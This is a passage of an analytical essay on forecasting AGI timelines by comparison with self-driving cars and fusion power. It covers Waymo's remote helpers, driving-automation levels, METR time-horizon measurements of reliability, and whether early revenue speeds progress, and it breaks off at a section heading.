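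He also said that very reputable people had been making wrong predictions throughout his 15 years in AI. But when Patel asked why AGI should take ten years rather than one or fifty, he said the problems felt solvable but difficult, and a decade felt right on average. His experience is a good reason to distrust demonstrations, but it gives much weaker support for a ten-year forecast.

Waymo's passengers also don't see everyone who keeps the cars moving. Karpathy suspects that the company has partly moved the driver out of sight, though he said he didn't know the details. Brooks describes customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who give a car instructions such as to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs like closing a door left open.

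The arrangement failed publicly on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up. Cars waiting for replies added to the traffic jams until Waymo paused the service.

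Brooks encountered a Waymo himself that November, on the steep street where he lives. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet, and an empty Waymo kept trying to squeeze past the overhanging load. Brooks walked at the car three times to force it back. Eventually it turned round and left, and he infers that a remote worker had directed it to. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round much sooner.

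How much the helpers matter depends on how often the cars need them. Brooks considers this rate the most important number in the business because it determines whether the taxis make money. He says people believe the cars need help every few miles, but doesn't say who believes this or why. If one helper could look after twenty cars, the company would have replaced most of the driving labour, even though its cars would fail Brooks's original test. AI in offices could similarly let one accountant supervise work that used to employ twenty, which would change accounting enormously without being AGI. The AI could also fail the way Waymo did in December, since copies of one model are likely to get stuck on the same problem at the same time.

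Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents in late 2025 is also a reason to give his intuition about AGI less weight. In October he expected to spend a decade getting agents to work. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, which introduces a video by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, contrasts his description of agents as "slop" that month with his calling them "alien tools" two months later. He could think better of coding agents and still believe that AGI will follow the course of self-driving, but his intuition about agents needed a large correction within two months.

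Brooks has changed his views less on AI than on self-driving taxis. In January 2026 he said coding assistants had made real progress in an important but narrow use, and called the current excitement about AI the craziest he had seen in fifty years. That summer he kept his forecast that no robot before 2050 will understand people the way a six-year-old does.

Around the turn of 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the more absolute claim that agents built on language models would *never* do what their makers promised. Newport quotes his description of them as "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*. According to the page introducing Wiblin's video, models now complete programming tasks that take a professional a full day. This doesn't refute Marcus, because their makers had promised digital employees, but it is harder to reconcile with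 his view than with Karpathy's. Karpathy always thought the problems were solvable, so he only has to change his dates.

### The argument from understood physics

Physicists know the laws behind fusion, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence. Those laws let fusion researchers calculate the triple product a reactor needs and measure how far each machine fell short. They still misjudged how long it would take to reach it. AGI forecasters also have to guess how far there is to go, so they seem to have even less reason to be confident.

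The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the fusion pioneers also lacked a theory they needed. Spitzer couldn't calculate how a turbulent plasma would behave, so researchers had to build machines to find out, much as AI researchers train a model to find out what it can do. Fusion is therefore more like AI than the argument assumes, and it doesn't show that people can understand everything that matters and still be late.

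AI researchers have made a lot of progress without much theory. Karpathy says they stumbled on the transformer, the network design behind language models. Asked how a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, he offered a guess and said nobody really knows. Brooks thinks today's artificial neurons are extraordinarily primitive, and recalls that deep learning unexpectedly beat other approaches to computer vision.

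Understanding how to build something doesn't mean anyone will build it. Hitler planned a railway network across Europe with rails three metres apart, about twice the usual width. It needed no new science, but nobody built it. Engineers did put people on the Moon, even though they had far more to discover first.

Brooks himself made a good forecast without a theory. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the key idea. Language models took off in 2023, and the main paper behind them was published in 2017. Brooks didn't know it would be language models, and he says he was lucky with the year, but he had watched the field long enough to judge roughly how fast ideas move through it.

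The lack of a theory is therefore an equally good objection to certainty that AGI will arrive in 2029 and to the date of 2300, which Brooks was giving in his talks by 2019.

### The view that only deployment will be slow

Other people accept self-driving as a precedent for how slowly AI will spread, but not for how slowly it will improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms, laws and social norms to change. They argue that diffusion is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

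Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on what AI can do are outside the AI itself. Hospitals are one of their examples. Prospect reports that they studied systems that predict conditions such as sepsis but often fail in real use, and that they expect AI to need decades to transform most fields. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

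Karpathy holds a version of this view. He expects AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual economic growth of the past two and a half centuries. According to The Decoder, when he changed his mind about coding agents, he said their intelligence now seemed well ahead of the tools, integrations and working habits around them.

Self-driving supports only part of this. Twelve years separated Karpathy's perfect ride from Waymo's fourteenth city, and for about the first half of that time the public had no driverless service that could spread. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay to unusual situations on the road, and handling those depends on what the car can do. Fusion supports it even less, because no one has a working power plant to deploy.

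A car that drives well on most days but can't be trusted alone is capable but not yet ready to deploy. In February 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor announced a paper on measuring this gap in AI agents. Unlike slow adoption, unreliability delays AGI itself. An AI accountant that invents a figure once a week can't yet do an accountant's job, even if every firm wants to use it.

### Did self-driving once have the same advantages?

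According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), Brooks thought the hubris about self-driving cars in 2018, when he published his first dated predictions, was about the same as the hubris about ChatGPT and AGI in 2023. He keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. That count depends on his strict definition of "driverless", and he chose which predictions to list. The list covers only executives, so Christiano could still be right that the engineers he knew were more cautious.

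The more general charge is that people once cited the same advantages for self-driving that they now cite for AI:

- Progress came in grades, with driver assistance already on sale while engineers worked on the higher levels.
- It brought in money early. Tesla's customers paid in advance for software that would supposedly let their cars earn fares as taxis.
- More input was going to mean better driving. By 2019 enthusiasts were pointing to half a million Teslas that collected data for the company's learning algorithms.
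- Regulators looked like a brief formality. In 2015 Musk predicted full autonomy by 2017 and approval a year later.
- Anyone could check. One of Brooks's readers admired Tesla's official video, then watched an owner's film from Britain and decided the car couldn't go half a mile on a main road without the driver stepping in.

People made the argument about cheap copies for self-driving cars too. A veteran of the 2000s robot-car races held by DARPA, the American military's research agency, recalled the idea that a company could spend billions getting one car to work and then copy it for almost nothing.

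If the charge is right, forecasters who relied on these advantages in 2016 would have been just as confident as AGI forecasters are now, and they would have been wrong. The two sides disagree about several things:

- Sceptics count driving among the abilities an AGI must have. Their opponents say that "nearly all cognitive work" leaves room for an exception.
- Brooks thinks a system that regularly calls a person for help hasn't done what its makers promised. For others it has arrived once the calls are rare enough to make it cheap.
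- Some sceptics take the lack of a theory of intelligence as a sign that AGI is far off, while others think it makes every date uncertain, including the late ones.
- Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay after AI can do a job in principle. Karpathy's experience at Tesla suggests that a great deal of it comes earlier, in making the system reliable.
- Defenders of early dates think AI really has the advantages that people only claimed for self-driving. A Tesla owner who paid in advance was buying a promise, for example, while a company that pays for a coding agent gets working code the same day. Sceptics reply that driver assistance was useful on the day of purchase too, and that its sales didn't tell anyone when the driver could stop watching the road.

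## Graded milestones, and how long the last part takes

Self-driving and fusion both progressed by degrees, and people tracked them closely. Defenders of early AGI dates often say that AGI will also come by degrees, but they treat powering a grid or driving without a human as all-or-nothing. Intermediate milestones make a technology easier to forecast only if the early ones are a good guide to the last. It also helps a great deal if a system that stalls one milestone short is still useful.

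### The gap between Level 2 and Level 4

SAE first published its levels of driving automation in January 2014. The levels look like successive steps, and many people expected carmakers to take them in order. A 2015 report for the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body at the OECD, described two routes to full automation. Carmakers could keep adding automation to ordinary cars until drivers had nothing left to do, or companies could start with driverless vehicles in a few places where driving is easy and gradually expand the area they covered.

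In July 2016 Elon Musk published a plan to improve Tesla's ordinary cars by having them learn from their owners' driving until they were ten times safer than a human driver. He guessed that regulators worldwide would want about six billion miles of evidence. Tesla was collecting about three million miles a day, and at that rate reaching six billion would take five and a half years.

Google's engineers had already given up on driver assistance as a route to self-driving cars. In the autumn of 2012 Google lent some employees cars that could drive themselves on the freeway, on condition that they kept watching the road. One employee turned round to search the back seat while the car was doing 65 miles an hour. Google then set out to build a car that needed no driver. Chris Urmson told a TED audience in 2015 that expecting driver assistance to turn into self-driving was like expecting to fly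 one day if you worked hard enough at jumping.

The gap is so wide because a car must be much more reliable when no driver is there to correct its mistakes. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles is a decent Level 2 car if its driver is attentive, but as a driverless taxi it would be in trouble every few days. Patel's figure for human drivers was one mistake per 400,000 miles, so the car would have to become 400 times more reliable to match them. Partial progress can even make the car more dangerous for a while, because a driver who hasn't touched the wheel for a month is less alert than one who has to take over every ten minutes. Level 2 also saves no labour, because someone has to sit in the driver's seat for the whole trip, however rarely the car makes a mistake.

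When Ford promised a Level 4 car for 2021, its chief technical officer said that it too had abandoned driver assistance as a stepping stone. Ford still missed the date. It knew about the gap between driver assistance and Level 4 but misjudged its size, so a naive belief that one leads steadily to the other can't explain all the failed forecasts of 2016.

### A smooth scale for fusion

Fusion researchers had a much better scale than carmakers did. Take a magnetic machine that runs steadily and releases fusion power *P*. The helium nuclei carry a fifth of that power, so they heat the plasma with P/5. By the definition of Q, the heating from outside is P/Q. Together these replace the heat that leaks away, so the share of the heating that the plasma provides for itself is

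(P/5) / (P/5 + P/Q) = Q/(Q + 5).

At a given temperature, this share also equals the machine's triple product divided by the triple product it would need to stay hot without outside heating. The fraction is 2% at a Q of 0.1, 17% at a Q of 1 and 67% at a Q of 10. Raising Q from 0.1 to 1 therefore means multiplying the triple product by about 8.5, while raising it from 1 to 10 means multiplying it by only 4, so the last part would be the quickest if nothing else mattered.

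A power station also has to deliver net electricity. If its heating equipment gets half of the electricity it uses into the plasma, and the plant turns 40% of all its heat, including what the heaters put in, back into electricity, Q has to reach 4 before the plant can run its own heaters. The magnets and pumps need more. A plant with a Q of 3 would therefore have no electricity to sell. A power station also needs, among other things that Q doesn't measure, walls that survive years of neutrons and a way to make tritium, which hardly occurs in nature.

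Graded milestones as such therefore fail condition (b) for both precedents. Forecasters had them, in fusion's case with equations attached, and were wrong anyway.

### Putting AGI on a scale

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scale that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens to the SAE's driving levels. It compares a system's performance with people's:

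- Level 1, "Emerging", is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Level 2, "Competent", is as good as the median skilled adult.
- Level 3, "Expert", matches the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 4, "Virtuoso", matches the 99th.
- Level 5, "Superhuman", beats everyone.

A system is general if it meets the standard on most tasks and narrow if it does so only in a particular area. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso.

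AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled human would be a general system at about Level 2, so only one of the five levels comes before AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), note that the general systems of 2024 were all still at that first level, "Emerging". The first version of ChatGPT was also "Emerging", and a model one week short of AGI would be too, so a forecaster can't use these levels to measure how fast AI is approaching AGI.

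According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the scale treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five degrees of it, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. These degrees would give forecasters more milestones to track.

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate axis, a choice that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises for its precision. But Level 4 was so much harder than Level 2 for cars because the car had to drive without someone watching. Similarly, a model could do expert work on average while a person still had to read every page.

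*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a percentage instead of levels. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Ten broad abilities, taken from a well-established theory of human intelligence, each count for 10% of the score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 57%.

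The total score rose by 30 points in 29 months, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero out of ten on storing long-term memories, so that score shows no upward trend to extrapolate. A model with full marks in everything else would get 90%, even though it forgot each day's work overnight and so couldn't hold down most jobs. Someone might solve the memory problem next year or in fifteen years, and the other nine scores are little help in predicting when. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people.

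A scale with a vague endpoint also makes forecasts hard to prove wrong. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his remark along with a warning from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the tests on which Astra did best, that a near-perfect score isn't proof of AGI. Ford could not have made a similar claim about its self-driving taxis, because passengers could see whether there was a driver.

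### Doing most of a job and doing all of it

Sceptics can argue that replacing a worker completely is the same kind of threshold as removing the driver from a car. Suppose an AI model takes over 90% of a job and does it in almost no time. One person can then do the work of ten. At 99%, one person can do the work of a hundred. But the firm still needs people for the last 1%, and it can't get more of them by renting more computers. That limit disappears only when the model can do the whole job. If the last 1% is like the unusual situations on the road, automating it could take longer than automating the other 99%.

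This is a good argument about the date of AGI, but a weaker one that AI will resemble self-driving in the meantime, because the person who handles the remaining 1% of an office job doesn't have to watch the model do the other 99%. A programmer can start ten AI agents and check their results later, but a Level 2 driver can't supervise ten cars.

OpenAI's researchers already work like this. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of them were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's people, or 30% of its computing power. Their employer sells the agents, but their answers still suggest that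 partial automation is worth more in AI research than in driving, where hardly any taxi company would have given up 40% of its drivers for lane-keeping software.

People are still needed, however. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff heard that research there advances mainly with help from AI rather than through AI working fully on its own, though they saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Partial systems can also earn money, which may help their makers finish developing them.

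### The march of nines

Karpathy's explanation for the slow last part of self-driving is what he calls the march of nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. He told Patel that every nine takes the same amount of work. If each costs *w*, then cutting the failure rate to *f* costs

w × log₁₀(1/f).

A demo that works nine times in ten takes *w*, and a product that fails once in 100,000 tries takes 5*w*, so the demo arrives a fifth of the way through. If you watch the success rate, progress then seems to stall, even though the engineers are working as fast as before. The second nine raises the rate by nine percentage points, and the third raises it by less than one.

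If each nine really takes the same amount of work, a forecaster only has to know how many nines a product needs and how long each takes. Tesla got through two or three in Karpathy's five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. Going from a serious failure every 1,000 miles to one every 100 million takes five nines, or eight to twelve years at that pace. Somebody who had done this sum in 2016 would have doubted any date before 2024, at least for cars that started at one serious failure every 1,000 miles.

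But nobody in 2016 knew the pace, and Karpathy's rule is an impression rather than a measurement. Nothing guarantees that each nine will take the same amount of work. The work could increase as the remaining failures get stranger, or a better method could add several nines at once, as language models did for the web-browsing agents he had worked on too early. He also suspects that software engineering is harder in some ways, because driving is a single activity and software covers a much wider range.

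The last nines are also slow to verify. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or *r* = 0.0000000109 per mile. If a fleet had exactly that death rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet with a perfect record is safer than this, we need *n* to be so large that a fleet no better than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of the same record. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so

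n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

If no deaths occurred, a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years, or 275 million miles, to show that their death rate was below the human one. With one death, they would need about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would mean waiting for about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

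Companies don't wait for that kind of proof. They track minor collisions and near misses, which are common enough to count, and hope that deaths fall in proportion. But new software can change the death rate, so miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The difficulty of proving safety can therefore delay self-driving cars even if they drive well.

### Time horizons at higher success rates

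METR has come closest to measuring a march of nines for AI. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% and 80% horizons had both been doubling about every seven months (207 and 204 days), but that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

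Progress has since sped up. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (presumably at 50% success), and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

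The recent pace at 80% is harder to estimate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI and the research group Epoch AI estimate that the index has recently grown by 14 to 16.4 points a year, so the 80% horizon should be doubling about every four months.

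The speed of progress has surprised some forecasters. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon at year's end would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative, though the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

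However, steps that look equal on METR's scale can differ in difficulty, as they can between the SAE's levels. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

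A 50% success rate is also far too low for most work. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher rates. He assumed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its chance of surviving then halves at regular intervals, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon for success rate *p* is

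Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

If a model has a 16-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, its 80% horizon is 16 × 0.322, or about 5.2 hours. The table continues the calculation and gives the time between a model reaching a given task length at 50% and one reaching it at the higher rate.

| Success rate | Horizon, if T₅₀ is 16 hours | Wait, doubling every 7 months | Wait, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
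| 80% | 5.2 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3.6 years | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |

Beyond 99% reliability, each extra nine divides the horizon by ten, so reaching the same task length takes another 3.3 doublings, or almost two years at the old pace and one year at the new one. If Ord's assumption holds and horizons keep growing exponentially, AI will add nines in equal steps, as Karpathy described, currently about twice as fast as his team did at Tesla.

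The measurements don't fit a constant failure rate very well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. For Claude Mythos Preview a year later, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks used then were too short to measure anything longer reliably. Even 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, so the model did worse on medium-length tasks than a constant failure rate predicts.

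The discrepancy grows at higher success rates. The kind of curve METR uses, drawn through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, gives about 4 minutes at 99%, not 14. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the 99% horizon would drop below one minute. A better result on very long tasks can therefore imply lower reliability on short ones if the 80% horizon is unchanged.

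OpenAI's internal figures show the same pattern. In the latest data, its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that rate predicts 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents complete 35%. In March they completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, where squaring predicts 5%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could account for part of the improvement since March.

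Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that the failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on for every AI model. Ord accepts this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, but points out that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well while giving 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

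Even the falling failure rate may only reflect a mixture of hard and easy tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour for some model, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Each task has a constant failure rate. Yet the model fails 27% of all tasks in the first hour and under 5% of those still running in the ninth, because nearly all the hard tasks have already failed by then. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's, however precise, cannot show whether the failure rate really falls during each task or the tasks are such a mixture.

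Zhao instead compares repeated attempts at the same task. If a model has a 50% chance of success at every task of a given length, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest, both attempts will succeed half the time. Using METR's records of repeated runs, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell as a task went on. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise, as it would if errors compounded. It also seemed to rise for some models in the newer data, but for none when Zhao included only tasks that people had been timed on. These results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao says he checked the proofs.

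METR reports that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails. An employer who couldn't tell these groups apart in advance would see the model fail half the time, but one who could would be able to delegate the reliable third with confidence, much as Waymo chooses where its cars drive.

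Nobody has measured a 99% horizon for any model. By Kalra and Paddock's reasoning, showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 300 different tasks without a failure, and METR's main suite had 228. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, which is plausible but untested.

Horizons also seem to be much shorter in real work than on tests. Naam estimates from the companies' figures that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, less than a thirtieth of what benchmark trends suggest. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. If the failure rate were constant, OpenAI's 46% success on tasks of about three hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes, well above the estimated 16. A good deal of the unreliability therefore comes from short tasks that the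 agents can't do, and a longer horizon doesn't automatically fix that.

### Which work can live with mistakes

How many nines of reliability a job needs depends on what happens to the mistakes. Suppose a person gives a model a task that would take her an hour. The model succeeds with probability *p*, she spends *c* hours checking the result, and she does the task herself if the model has failed. This takes her *c* + (1 − *p*) hours on average, which is less than an hour whenever *c* is less than *p*. Leaving aside its price, a model that succeeds 46% of the time is therefore worth using if checking takes less than 46% as long as doing the work. In a Level 2 car, checking takes as long as driving, so *c* is 1 and no success rate short of perfection saves any time.

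When nobody checks a model's work, the reliability it needs depends on how much damage a failure would do. If handing over a task saves $100 and an unnoticed failure costs $1,000, the model breaks even at 90% reliability. If the failure costs $10 million, it breaks even at 99.999%, which by Karpathy's rule takes five times as much work to reach. He and Patel could therefore both be right about software, because its bugs range from harmless to ruinous.

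| Work | Can someone check it first? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that has good tests | Yes, often automatically | Yes, until it goes live |
| Drafting a contract | Yes, by reading it | Yes, until someone signs |
| Changing a live payment system | Partly, in a trial run | Often not |
| Sending ambulances | Hardly, there is no time | No |
| Choosing a research project | Only by an expert's opinion | Yes, but the months are gone |

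Writing code and contracts leaves more room for mistakes than driving does, and Christiano was right that much skilled work is like this. Dispatching ambulances leaves about as little as driving. Running a payment system falls in between, because engineers can test a change on 1% of customers first, while a driver can't test a left turn that way. People also reorganise work to make it more forgiving. Much of the procedure at banks, hospitals and software firms exists so that one person can catch another's mistake.

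Research projects tolerate errors because a bad choice does little immediate harm, but it is hard to tell a good choice from a bad one. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, so models may improve fastest at the work where their mistakes matter least.

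The variation in OpenAI's success rates is harder to explain. Its agents succeed at 79% of jobs that involve monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models to users, even though code is generally considered easy to check. Checking can reveal that an agent has failed, but it doesn't make the agent able to do the task.

OpenAI's staff still think they are better than the models at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them, who works on the first stage of training, said he wasn't at all sure this would last. If it does last for a while, AI could do the work that fills most of the hours in most office jobs years before it can do any of those jobs entirely, because nearly every skilled job includes decisions that nobody can check in time. For example, a software engineer may spend the morning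 writing code whose errors her tests will catch, and the afternoon deciding whether to move a bank's accounts onto it.

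## Revenue and other feedback before the goal is reached

A bank can pay for an AI model that writes its engineer's morning code years before any model can make her afternoon decisions. Defenders of early AGI dates put a lot of weight on this early income, because it can help pay for the work that remains. Their argument has four steps, and any of them could fail:

1. A partly capable model sells. This fails if customers try it and cancel, or if free models get so good that nobody can charge much more than the cost of running one.
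2. The sales bring in money for the next model, either as profit or by convincing investors. This fails if costs grow as fast as sales or investors lose patience.
3. The money buys computing power and staff. This fails if there aren't enough chips, power stations or researchers, because then extra money mostly raises their price.
4. More computing power and staff produce a better model. This fails if the returns to each unit of compute fall too far, or if the model improves in ways that customers don't care about.

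The loop also has to bring in more money than it uses. Suppose a company spends $10 billion developing a model and earns $12 billion from it after running costs. The next model can have a bigger budget. If the company earns only $6 billion, the budget shrinks unless investors make up the difference, which they will do only while they believe in the goal.

### Self-driving before it had passengers

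Companies working on self-driving cars already had products to sell in 2016. Mobileye, an Israeli firm that makes cameras and chips for driver assistance, had revenue of $358 million that year and made a profit. Intel agreed to buy it the next year for $15.3 billion. In October 2016 Tesla began charging an extra $3,000 for "Full Self-Driving Capability", software it had not yet finished. By 2022 the price was $15,000.

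These sales paid for little of the work on driverless taxis. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that companies had spent roughly $100 billion on self-driving, and nearly all of it came from parent companies and investors. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, gave a similar figure in October 2022 when he explained why Ford was giving up on Argo AI, which it had counted on for its Level 4 cars. Ford and Volkswagen had put billions into Argo, but Farley said nobody had found a way to make such cars profitable at scale. Argo closed, and Ford turned to driver assistance, which it could sell immediately. General Motors had spent over $10 billion on Cruise, which investors once valued at $30 billion, but in December 2024 it also stopped funding the robotaxis and moved the work into driver assistance.

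So for Ford and GM, driver assistance competed with full self-driving for funding, and it was the safer investment once money was tight. An AI company could make the same choice if it found that a cheap chatbot with advertising earned more than research into better models.

Waymo survived because Alphabet kept funding it. In February 2026, Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and Alphabet remained the majority owner. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's revenue, but the Financial Times reported annualized revenue of more than $350 million shortly before the funding round. Waymo gave 1.5 million rides in California in September, which would bring in about $370 million a year if the average ride brought in $20. The round raised more than forty times that amount.

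### The promise of fleet data

Self-driving enthusiasts talked most about a feedback loop based on data rather than money. Cars with driver assistance would record their owners' driving, the recordings would improve the software, and better software would sell more cars. In January 2016 Mobileye announced a system in which ordinary cars would send back data for detailed road maps, and GM and Volkswagen signed up. Tesla's July 2016 plan relied on the same idea.

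Karpathy explained Tesla's version in April 2019, at the event where Musk promised a million robotaxis. Suppose the software mistakes a car with a bicycle strapped to the back for two separate vehicles. Engineers collect similar images from the fleet, people label them correctly, and the engineers retrain the network and send it to the cars. Then they look for its next mistake. Musk added that owners were training the network all the time, whether or not Autopilot was on.

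This improved the software, but more slowly than Musk predicted. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and none did. Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020 after roughly 20 million miles of testing on public roads. Tesla owners covered that distance in a week at the rate the company reported in 2016, three million miles a day.

Waymo's miles were more useful, partly because its cars had laser sensors and trained test drivers and only had to master a few suburbs. But the comparison also suggests that Tesla wasn't short of miles. A situation that comes up once in ten million miles would have occurred about 110 times a year across Tesla's fleet. Engineers still had to notice those moments, work out what the car should have done, and fit the answer into a computer small enough for a car.

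Some forecasters expected fleet data to bring self-driving quickly. The data arrived, but it wasn't the main thing missing. Revenue is more flexible than fleet data because an AI company can spend it on chips, staff or data, whichever is scarcest. However, if AI models need an idea nobody has had yet, such as a new way to form long-term memories, a company with ten times the revenue can hire more people to look for it but may not find it ten times sooner.

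### Selling fusion power in advance

Fusion companies have customers too, although they have no electricity to deliver. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy at least 50 megawatts from Helion's first plant, starting in 2028. In 2025 Google agreed to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth Fusion Systems' first plant, and the Italian energy company Eni followed with a contract worth over $1 billion.

Such contracts help a company raise money, but they normally bring in no income until the plant runs. They are also weak evidence of when it will run. If Helion never delivers, Microsoft can buy its electricity elsewhere, so it could reasonably sign even if it thought success unlikely.

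By mid-2025 private fusion companies had raised about $9.8 billion, according to the Fusion Industry Association, their trade body. A few sell by-products of their research. Commonwealth Fusion Systems supplies magnets to other laboratories, and SHINE Technologies, in Wisconsin, uses its nuclear technology to make medical isotopes and plans to work up to energy. SHINE's plan is a real attempt to earn revenue and learn from a product before reaching the goal, but isotopes are a much smaller market than electricity, and making them doesn't require a plasma that releases more energy than it takes in.

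Early revenue therefore passes both parts of the test when AGI is compared with fusion. Fusion researchers never had it, and stagnant budgets were one of the reasons they ran late. An income like Anthropic's would have paid for all the fusion programmes that Congress didn't fund. It would have helped Spitzer less in 1951, because he was mistaken about how plasmas behave, but he could have built his machines earlier and discovered the mistake sooner.

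### What AI companies earn

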